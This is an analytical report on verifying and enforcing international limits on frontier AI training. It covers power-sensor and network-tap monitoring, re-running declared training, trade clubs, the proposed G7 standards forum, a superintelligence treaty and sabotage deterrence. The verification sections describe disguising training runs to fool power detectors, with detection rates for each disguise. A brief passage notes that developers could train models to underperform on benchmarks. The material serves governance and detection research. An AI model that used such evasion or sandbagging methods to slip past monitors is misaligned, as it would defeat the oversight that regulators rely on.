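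Inspectors could also check that a data centre is physically unsuited to large-scale training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data. A finished model can run on far fewer chips, which send out little more than text. An operator could therefore divide its chips into groups (of 128, for example) with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the network equipment, without seeing any code.

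Scher and Thiergart consider limiting connection speeds one of the best options if states need verification soon. However, slow connections could also prevent permitted uses such as generating video, and the limits would become less effective if developers learned to train models over slower connections.

Cloud companies could do some of the checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares them to banks, because both are intermediaries through which regulated activity passes. But developers and governments that run their own chips could avoid these checks, because they don't need a cloud company.

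### Security features inside chips

Some AI chips can already process encrypted data without revealing it to their operator. A more advanced version could produce a signed record of the code and data used to make each model. Inspectors would learn more from these records than from any external measurement, and the model could still remain secret.

These features would be especially useful for a required safety test. A chip could certify that the developer tested the same model that customers use, and give inspectors only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. But the result's value depends on the quality of the test, and Scher and Thiergart warn that researchers still struggle to measure everything a model can do.

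The bigger problem is trust in the hardware. A state that wants to cheat has physical control of its chips and may influence the company that makes them. Security features also have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion.

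### Power sensors

Researchers made more progress with external sensors in 2026. Training has a recognisable pattern of electricity use, partly because the chips repeatedly update the model's parameters, which they do not do when running a finished model.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other tasks. Their software distinguished between training, the use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

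Researchers also disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a detector trained on only the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the samples for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model, until an additional rule raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors record a chip's supply current while it does permitted work, and an alarm later sounds if the current no longer matches the recording. In a test on one H200 GPU, the method detected all 188 periods of hidden training, with a typical delay of three seconds.

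The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips. The original recording must also be complete and free of tampering. Constant alarms will alert inspectors if they forget to include a permitted task, but if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor may miss training without any sign of trouble.

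A single meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Other computing work with a similar pattern of power use could also trigger it. The method has not yet been shown to work on measurements from a real data centre.

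Power meter readings do not show whether a model is safe or dangerous, but they reveal much less than access to code would. Faster sensors are more intrusive, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers can use similar physical signals to reconstruct parts of a model.

### Network taps

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would calculate a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, for each piece of data passing through, and inspectors would keep only the hashes. Later they could choose some at random and ask the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility. If the operator had altered the data, its hash would not match the one the inspectors had kept.

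A modest sample is enough to catch widespread false reporting. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of detecting an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much data the site handles.

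Taps would also help enforce a rule on secure storage, because they could show whether a model's weights had left through the network. They couldn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, so guards would still have to watch the doors. The operator would have to keep the original data, including users' conversations, for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Taps between individual chips would reveal more about the work itself, but Baker and colleagues expect that the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign some hardware.

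### Re-running declared work

During training, a developer can save copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used. Inspectors then choose a few intervals at random and rerun the training from one saved copy to the next on computers that both sides trust. If the results roughly match the saved copies, the developer probably did the work it declared.

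Inspectors can then compare the total work they have confirmed with what the data centre could have done. Suppose a site's 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors confirm how the operator used 6.9 million of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the missing 300,000 chip-hours are enough for 4.3 × 10²³ operations. An operator hiding work in such gaps would need about 23 months to reach a limit of 10²⁵ operations.

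In practice, accounts of computing use would not match exactly. For example, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

Re-running training gives strong evidence about a model's history and whether its developer kept to a training limit. But the secure computers would have to hold the model, its data and the developer's training methods, which are some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

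### Staff and intelligence agencies

Many people help develop a frontier AI model, and any of them could be a witness. OpenAI credited 287 people in its paper on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues. Under a whistleblower programme, inspectors could regularly meet employees in private, show them some of their employer's declarations and ask whether they were true. Anonymity and financial rewards would encourage people to report violations. In ordinary interviews, inspectors would instead look for inconsistencies that staff revealed by accident.

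Both methods can help with all four rules. For example, employees would usually know whether their company followed the required security practices. The two sides could agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, to protect other secrets. But nobody knows how reliable these methods would be against a small, loyal team under close surveillance. There may also be fewer witnesses in future because, according to Anthropic, AI is doing more of the work of building its successors.

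Intelligence agencies are useful for finding undeclared sites because they do not need the other state's permission. They already operate, and they can search far beyond what an agreement allows inspectors to see. However, a government may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained its evidence, so other countries have to trust its claims. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since both would have good reason to. Many middle powers would still prefer evidence they could examine themselves.

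### Secrecy and access

States can make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. As Scher and Thiergart point out, inspectors could already check what chips are doing by reading the code that runs on them. But a government would hesitate to show a rival the code for its best models.

The main proposal for avoiding this choice is a secure computing facility that both sides help guard. The inspectors would control the computers, and the inspected state would control what left the building. Models and data could go in, but only short answers such as "passed" would come out. Neither side would have to trust the other with the full information.

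A sensor could also contain a hidden spying device. The two sides could agree on a simple common design and take apart a random sample of the sensors. If they published the design, outside experts could look for flaws, but so could governments that wanted to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could become a guide for evaders. States might therefore publish some methods and keep others secret.

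### How a compute threshold ages

Verification also depends on what size of training run the rule covers. Suppose training efficiency improves sixfold each year. A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 6² = 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. At the chip speed used above, the time to train such a model also falls quickly:

| | Operations needed | With 10,000 H100s | With 1,000 H100s |
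|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 1.3 years |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days |

States could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller sites and keep more exact accounts. In the earlier example, the unexplained chip-hours would add up to 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in less than seven months.

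On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers.

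The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. Even so, the disclosure shows that a widely used threshold already misses some models near the frontier.

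A rule could instead apply to a developer's total compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure had reached almost $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A company spending this much would be easy to identify even if each of its training runs stayed below a per-run limit. But the rule would miss a small, efficient developer.

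States could also measure the model itself. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers stop at agreed levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on loss should go out of date more slowly than a limit on compute. However, it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need access to the model to confirm its loss.

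### What inspectors could miss

#### Hidden sites and smuggled chips

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images of data centres recognised every AI site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket.

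They conclude that as thresholds get lower, the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Even at thresholds of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, inspectors could not completely rule out a site that a government had deliberately hidden.

Chip smuggling makes compliance harder to check because inspectors do not know how many chips to look for. Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100s in China would be enough for 66 sites with 10,000 chips each. Most of these chips may be in ordinary commercial use. An agreement could let owners declare them without punishment, but inspectors would have no reliable total to check the declarations against. Old chips normally matter less as faster ones appear, but better training methods allow the same hidden chips to train more capable models.

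#### Released models and better software

Tracking chips does little to control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because many users run them on too few chips for inspectors to monitor. Inspectors could confirm that a developer tested a model before its release, but they couldn't check what everyone did with it afterwards.

Software can also advance without new chips. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of this research, even if training runs do not grow much.

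Baker and colleagues doubt that states could permanently stop a particular capability from spreading. Inspectors could instead focus on the newest and largest models. This would give governments time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap.

### Why imperfect detection can still deter

A government may decide not to cheat even if it would probably escape discovery. Suppose a secret training run is worth 10 to it if nobody finds out, and discovery would cost it 30. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the expected gain is

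10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*.

Cheating is worthwhile only if *p* is below 25%.

Long secret projects are more likely to be found because inspectors have more chances to find them. If the chance of discovery is 10% each month, it reaches 72% over a year. In Kimpson and colleagues' data-centre simulation, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of metering still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs.

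Hiding a training run also takes money and time. In small-scale experiments, one way of disguising the training required 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. The extra chips and electricity would give inspectors and intelligence agencies more to notice.

Imperfect checks can also reassure governments that want to keep an agreement. In the earlier example with a 15% risk of disaster, a country should hold back if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same. Inspections could raise its confidence above that level without making it certain.

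Inspectors will sometimes find ambiguous evidence, and an accusation based on a faulty sensor could destroy the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation and then, if necessary, inspecting more closely or temporarily shutting down the suspected chips.

Deterrence is weakest when the prize is very large. If the secret run in the example were worth 100 instead of 10, a government would cheat unless the chance of discovery were at least 77%. Discovery must also come early enough for others to respond. With the same 10% monthly chance of discovery, a project that takes only six months has a 53% chance of finishing unnoticed.

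## What would make an agreement enforceable

Inspectors can report that a government has broken a rule, but they cannot punish it. Other member states have to do that, and they may prefer to look away. Since no world authority can compel anyone, an agreement is enforceable only under three conditions:

- members are likely to notice a breach early enough to act
- a government that breaks the rule can expect the others to respond
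- each member gains more by complying than by leaving

Detection is worth little without a response. In the earlier example, a secret training run was worth 10 to a government if nobody found out, and discovery cost it 30. That assumed the other members would always punish a cheat they had caught. Suppose instead that they respond with probability *r*, and that an unpunished cheat keeps the 10. If *p* is still the chance of discovery, the expected gain from cheating is

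10 − 40*pr*.

A government gains by cheating unless *pr*, the chance of being caught times the chance that the others then respond, is at least 25%. Inspectors who catch half of all cheats will deter a government that thinks the others are 60% likely to respond, but not one that puts the chance at 40%. If a government thinks the chance of a response is below 25%, even inspectors who catch every cheat won't deter it.

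A threat is credible if the states making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down, or if they have made it hard to back down. Governments can also leave an agreement openly, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving openly requires no concealment, so governments stay mainly because membership is valuable to them.

### What members can give or withhold

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would check whether each country's regulator holds developers to agreed minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. National regulators would deal with the developers, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn the developers' secrets.

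Such a ban is easiest to apply to AI services that a foreign company sells directly. It is much harder to apply to a car, because a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design it. The timber trade has a similar problem with wood from badly managed forests, and deals with it by auditing every company that handles the wood. Doing the same for all the goods that AI now helps to make would be a heavy burden.

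The best idea in Trager and colleagues' proposal is to require states to write the import and export restrictions into their own laws as a condition of certification. This would make the threat of punishment more credible. Each member normally hopes that the others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this rule a government that refused to punish would risk its own access to members' markets. Shipping has a related arrangement. If a country falls short of the International Maritime Organization's key standards, foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away, and other countries' ships may face delays after visiting its ports.

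Members could also stop supplying chips to uncertified countries. This works slowly, because the chips a country already has will run for years. Cutting off access to cloud services and hosted models works faster, since a provider can close an account within hours. Both measures reduce suppliers' sales and give the excluded country a reason to build its own industry, as China is doing with chips.

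Members could also reward compliance by giving one another supervised use of the best models, along with computing power and detailed test results. But they can't take back the weights of an open model, so shared access helps enforcement only if the supplier can still withdraw it.

The remaining instrument is a penalty on ordinary trade, which need not involve AI at all.

### Nordhaus's climate club

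The most detailed study of such penalties, *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), concerns climate change. It describes a club as a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something that benefits them all. A club lasts if each member gains more than it pays, members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and no member wants to leave. Nobody can exclude a country from a more stable climate, which is why agreements without penalties stay small, as Barrett found. Members of Nordhaus's club therefore deny outsiders free access to their markets.

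Each member would keep its domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed level. All members would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus also considered a tariff on only the carbon emitted in making each product, but found that it would do little to get countries to join. American coal-fired power stations, for example, are a major source of emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

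He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. In one example, the agreed price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding what to do. The figures are its net benefits in billions of dollars a year:

| | Joins | Stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

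Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions if it joined, and would avoid $3.4 billion more in climate damage. With the tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out. It would gain $36.7 billion if it joined, because it would then collect tariffs from the countries still outside.

No region joined in any version without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, tariffs of 3% or more achieved all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, tariffs of 5% or more achieved nearly all of them. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, so at medium tariff rates the world's average carbon price was lower, and pollution fell less, than with a target of $50.

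The threat is credible in the model because small tariffs help the country that imposes them. A 1% American tariff on Chinese goods, for example, raises American income by 0.1% and lowers China's by 0.018%. This result depends on outsiders not retaliating.

Nordhaus also left out payments between members, because they can make a club unstable. Suppose three members share a gain of 300 and a majority decides how to divide it. If each gets 100, two can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. An AI club that negotiated each member's share of computing power every year would risk the same instability. Fixed terms of access for every certified member would give them less to dispute.

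### The choice facing one AI exporter

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a country sells $40 billion of AI services abroad each year, at a profit of $10 billion, and a club of other countries requires safety tests before release. Complying would cost the country $3 billion a year in testing and lost sales but save it $1 billion in damage from cyberattacks, for a net cost of $2 billion.

If club members buy 30% of the country's AI exports, exclusion would cost it $3 billion in profit, and it should comply. If they buy only 10%, exclusion would cost $1 billion, and it should stay out. At 20%, exclusion and compliance would cost the same. A stricter rule with a net cost of $7 billion would work only if members bought at least 70% of the exports. These figures assume that the country cannot sell the same services elsewhere. If it could replace half of the lost sales, members would need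 to buy twice as large a share of its exports.

Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, a ban also hurts the countries that impose it, because their hospitals and companies lose a supplier. A tariff would hurt them less, but a tariff on AI alone would be too weak. At 2%, it would collect at most $240 million from the $12 billion of AI services that members buy. Suppose members also buy $300 billion of other goods from this country. A 2% tariff on those goods would collect up to $6 billion. If exporters had to absorb half of that, they would lose $3 billion, again more than the cost of complying.

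#### Trade law

A tariff of this kind would penalize shoemakers for their government's AI policy, which would be hard to defend under the World Trade Organization (WTO) rules against discrimination. Certifying whole countries is also harder to defend than testing every model on the same terms, because two equally safe models from different countries could be treated differently.

Nordhaus accepts that his tariffs would conflict with current trade law. He would rather amend the law than stretch its exceptions, and the amendment would also forbid retaliation. But the WTO normally decides by consensus, so a country that expected to pay the tariff could block the change. If members relied on the WTO's security exception instead, other governments could use it to justify ordinary protectionism.

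#### Retaliation

Retaliation is the main weakness of a club whose target is the United States or China. Suppose the exporter's compliance is worth $3 billion a year to club members, but the exporter responds to their penalty with tariffs that cost them $4 billion. The members would do better to give in, unless they feared that other countries would then leave the club. A small economy can rarely do that much damage, but a great power can, and it can also exempt from its tariffs any member that drops the penalty.

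### The forum proposed at Évian

AI executives presented G7 leaders with a version of conditional access at Évian on 17 June 2026, five days after the US government's order suspended Fable and Mythos. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum to set standards for testing models. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), his colleague Chris Lehane hoped that democratic countries could use the standards to keep their access to frontier models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, an international body he once chaired.

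Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei wanted the coalition to cover access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China. The meeting produced no binding commitments.

Altman stated the bargain more directly two weeks later in the Financial Times. His proposed forum would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that the forum would certify both countries and companies. This resembles the scheme of Trager and colleagues, except that the United States would lead it and American companies would supply most of the reward.

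#### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis described a body that the United States could create first. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers pay for and a federal agency oversees. The new body would use benchmarks to decide which AI models counted as frontier models, regardless of where they came from or whether their weights were open.

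At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Amodei would go further and let a federal agency block releases from the start, according to Axios.

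Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, see several weaknesses in an industry-funded body. Credit-rating agencies also took money from the companies they rated, and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Another weakness is that developers currently decide what to show testers. Nguyen and colleagues would tie multiyear funding to guaranteed access, including to models that a developer uses only internally. They also expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American body's standards, and would reserve seats for allied governments.

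In his article for Brookings, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, proposed two changes to the executives' offer. He wants governments and civil society to help write the standards, and he wants the standards to be enforceable. These changes would make the forum more legitimate and give it some force. Wheeler also wants the standards to cover competition, for example by giving smaller developers access to computing power. The companies that proposed the forum might stop supporting it if it included rules on competition.

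The US government has not committed to any of this. It circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort lost momentum. When the White House announced its voluntary accord with developers on 29 September, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

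#### If a great power broke the forum's rules

If a Chinese developer released a frontier model without the required tests, the United States could bar the model from its market, though this would do some harm to the American companies that used it. But China already faces limits on American chips and has no access to models such as Mythos, so the forum could take little more away. If the chip trade excluded China whatever it did, as Amodei suggested, China would also gain nothing by complying. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* likewise says that China has no clear reason to follow an American standards body.

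China also weakens the forum's leverage over other countries by offering an alternative to American models. On the day of the Évian lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join China's own AI organisation, as The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports. If American models were worth $10 billion a year to a country and free Chinese ones $7 billion, losing the American models would cost it only $3 billion a year.

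If the United States broke the rule, perhaps by letting a favoured company skip the tests, its own officials would oversee the body that had to object. Allies could threaten to stop recognising American certificates, but few would believe them, because carrying out the threat would mean giving up the best models, which are made in the United States.

The forum would be most effective against countries that depend on American AI and have no good substitute. The United States could cut them off immediately with little harm to itself. That might stop a smaller country from sheltering criminals or careless developers, but most frontier models come from the two countries the forum could not control.

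### A club of middle powers

Middle powers could instead start without either great power. Trager and colleagues advise states to consider beginning with a small group and expanding it later, partly because a functioning group would give its members a fallback if wider talks failed, which would also strengthen their position in those talks.

The members' most credible offer would be a single test that they all accept. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certification can open foreign markets and reduce duplicate costs, so companies have a business reason to seek it. The electrical industry has a similar system, in which countries agree not to repeat each other's tests. Members have good reason to keep such a promise because it also benefits their own buyers and companies.

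States could reserve public contracts for certified models. If 1% of the EU's public purchasing went to AI, that would be about 20 billion euros a year, enough to interest developers.

Suppose Washington told American developers to stop giving models to foreign testers, and one of them released a powerful model without a certificate. The club could respond in several ways:

| Response | Cost to members | Would others believe it? |
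|---|---|---|
| Exclude the new model from public contracts | Public bodies use an older or weaker model | Probably, for some months |
| Ban the new model from their markets | Companies fall behind foreign competitors | Only if a good substitute exists |
| Ban all the developer's models | Hospitals, banks and ministries lose services they rely on | Hardly |
| Withhold chip equipment or memory | Lost exports and probable American retaliation | Hardly |

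Even the mildest response might lead Washington to threaten tariffs or restrict chip exports. If it targeted only Japan, the other members would be tempted to stay quiet. Laws that automatically excluded uncertified models would help, because no government would have to make a new decision to confront the United States. But parliaments can repeal such laws, and Washington would press them to do so.

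China would be no easier to punish. Members could keep an uncertified Chinese model out of public contracts and large cloud services, but they could not stop people from running it on private computers. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths.

A middle-power club could therefore influence companies that would rather pass a test than lose a contract, but it could not make a great power give up a secret military project, or slow a race that the great power thought it was winning.

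### The superintelligence treaty

Scher and colleagues want an agreement strong enough to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and give the United States and China control of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states.

Scher and colleagues explain why an agreement needs both the United States and China. If the United States paused alone, Chinese developers might catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody else did, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years, so other countries would have to join too. In return, they would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused could face sanctions.

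The ban would start below the amount of computation used to train some models already in public use. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. The ban would last until researchers had succeeded for several years in making AI do what people intend, which could take decades.

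Such a treaty would be very hard to reconcile with a growth priority. If AI would raise yearly growth from 2% to 3%, a 20-year delay would leave income about 18% lower than otherwise. The loss might be smaller, since companies would still be learning to use existing models. Scher and colleagues also admit that the United States would give up its lead and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They think the danger of extinction justifies these drawbacks, but acknowledge that neither great power was worried enough in 2025 to agree. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits later.

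#### If the United States or China broke the treaty

Members would enforce the treaty first by limiting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. They would then use diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans, and as a last step could act to disrupt a forbidden project. These measures might well stop a small country if both great powers supported them.

But if one of the great powers were the violator, only the other would be strong enough to respond, and neither could be outvoted in a council of two. The other power would also have very little time to act. At the chip speed used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in 29 days, and sanctions usually take much longer to have an effect. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using AI. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that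 make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

The most believable response to a violation would be for the other country to resume its own training. It would give up little by doing so, because neither country wants to fall behind. The threat would deter a government that feared a race more than it wanted to win one, as in the assurance game, but not one that expected to win. Carrying out the threat would also end the treaty.

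### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the great powers will restrain each other even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes one version of this idea, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others with AI. They could begin with secret cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, in the extreme case, strike data centres with missiles.

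Rivals would have reason to act against a state's superintelligence project whether it went well or badly, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could threaten their survival and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they suggest that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside those centres.

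*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that stability would require each side to see the other's projects clearly and be able to sabotage them. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. These show that governments do use sabotage, but Germany was already at war with its attackers, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a closer case that is less encouraging for their theory. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

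A secret cyberattack by one great power on the other is quite believable, because it costs little and the attacker can deny it. But secrecy weakens the attack as a signal, because engineers may mistake sabotage of a training run for a fault in their own software, or an ordinary fault for foreign sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers made frontier projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would remain. That threat is much less believable against a country with nuclear weapons, and much more dangerous to carry out.

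#### Misjudgement

A government might also attack the wrong project. Suppose a rival has 1,000 large data centres, and 50 of them are taking part in a forbidden project. Intelligence agencies correctly identify 40 of the 50, but also suspect 10% of the innocent sites, which is another 95. If the government attacked every suspected site, about 70% of its targets would be innocent. Some of them might be running software for hospitals or banks.

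Inspections could reduce the share of innocent sites that come under suspicion from 10% to 1%. Only about a fifth of suspected sites would then be innocent. Deterrence by sabotage therefore needs much of the same inspection as a treaty, although its appeal is that rivals would not have to cooperate.

The United States and China have not agreed which AI projects would justify an attack. An American company might describe its next model as a commercial product while Chinese officials see it as a bid for military dominance. Middle powers could do little if either side were mistaken, though some host data centres that might become targets.

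### Many members or strong duties

According to Nordhaus, nearly all studies of climate agreements find that coalitions are either small or shallow. AI diplomacy has followed the same pattern so far. All 193 UN member states could join the Global Dialogue because it imposed no obligations. Tanner and colleagues report that at Évian, the G7 and five partner countries (India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt) could discuss more specific matters, such as sharing information about incidents.

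For frontier training, which countries join an agreement matters more than how many. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. Suppose danger is proportional to computing power, and a strong rule halves the danger from the training it covers. An agreement between those two countries would reduce the total danger by 45%, while the same rule among countries with 5% of the computing power would reduce it by 2.5%. A weak declaration that every country signed might reduce it by 2%. The agreement between the United States and China would reduce danger by far the most, but it is also the hardest to get.

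Agreements on other problems need many members, because one country that doesn't screen DNA orders or help investigate cyberattacks can undo much of the others' work.

A single framework could give its members different duties. All states would have to report serious incidents and help with investigations. Those with frontier developers would also have to supervise testing. Basing the extra duties on what a country's developers could build would avoid a fixed list of privileged states like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

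### Easing the conflict with growth

A narrow rule is easier to enforce because members give up less by obeying it. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities unless their models reached the frontier. Testing models on benchmarks would identify efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. But a developer could train its model to do badly on the benchmarks, so testers would need some questions that developers had never seen.

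Hassabis proposes staged duties, which let governments see whether a rule works before they make it compulsory. The compulsory stage may never come, however, because companies can always argue that the tests aren't ready. States could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the tests will become compulsory on a fixed date, for example after two years, unless a large majority votes to postpone them.

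Penalties could also come in stages. A first breach might block only a developer's new model, much as the FAA's Category 2 rating blocks only new flights. Members would be more likely to impose a small penalty than a large one, and the developer would still have something to lose if it broke the rules again.

Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, so a treaty would have to leave their content to a technical body. A government that puts growth first might also want the rule to expire after a few years. That would make joining less risky, but it would weaken enforcement near the end, when members would have little reason to fear exclusion. It would be safer to review the rule on a fixed date and keep it in force until members agreed on a new one. A government that disliked the old rule could still leave, but it would lose market access.
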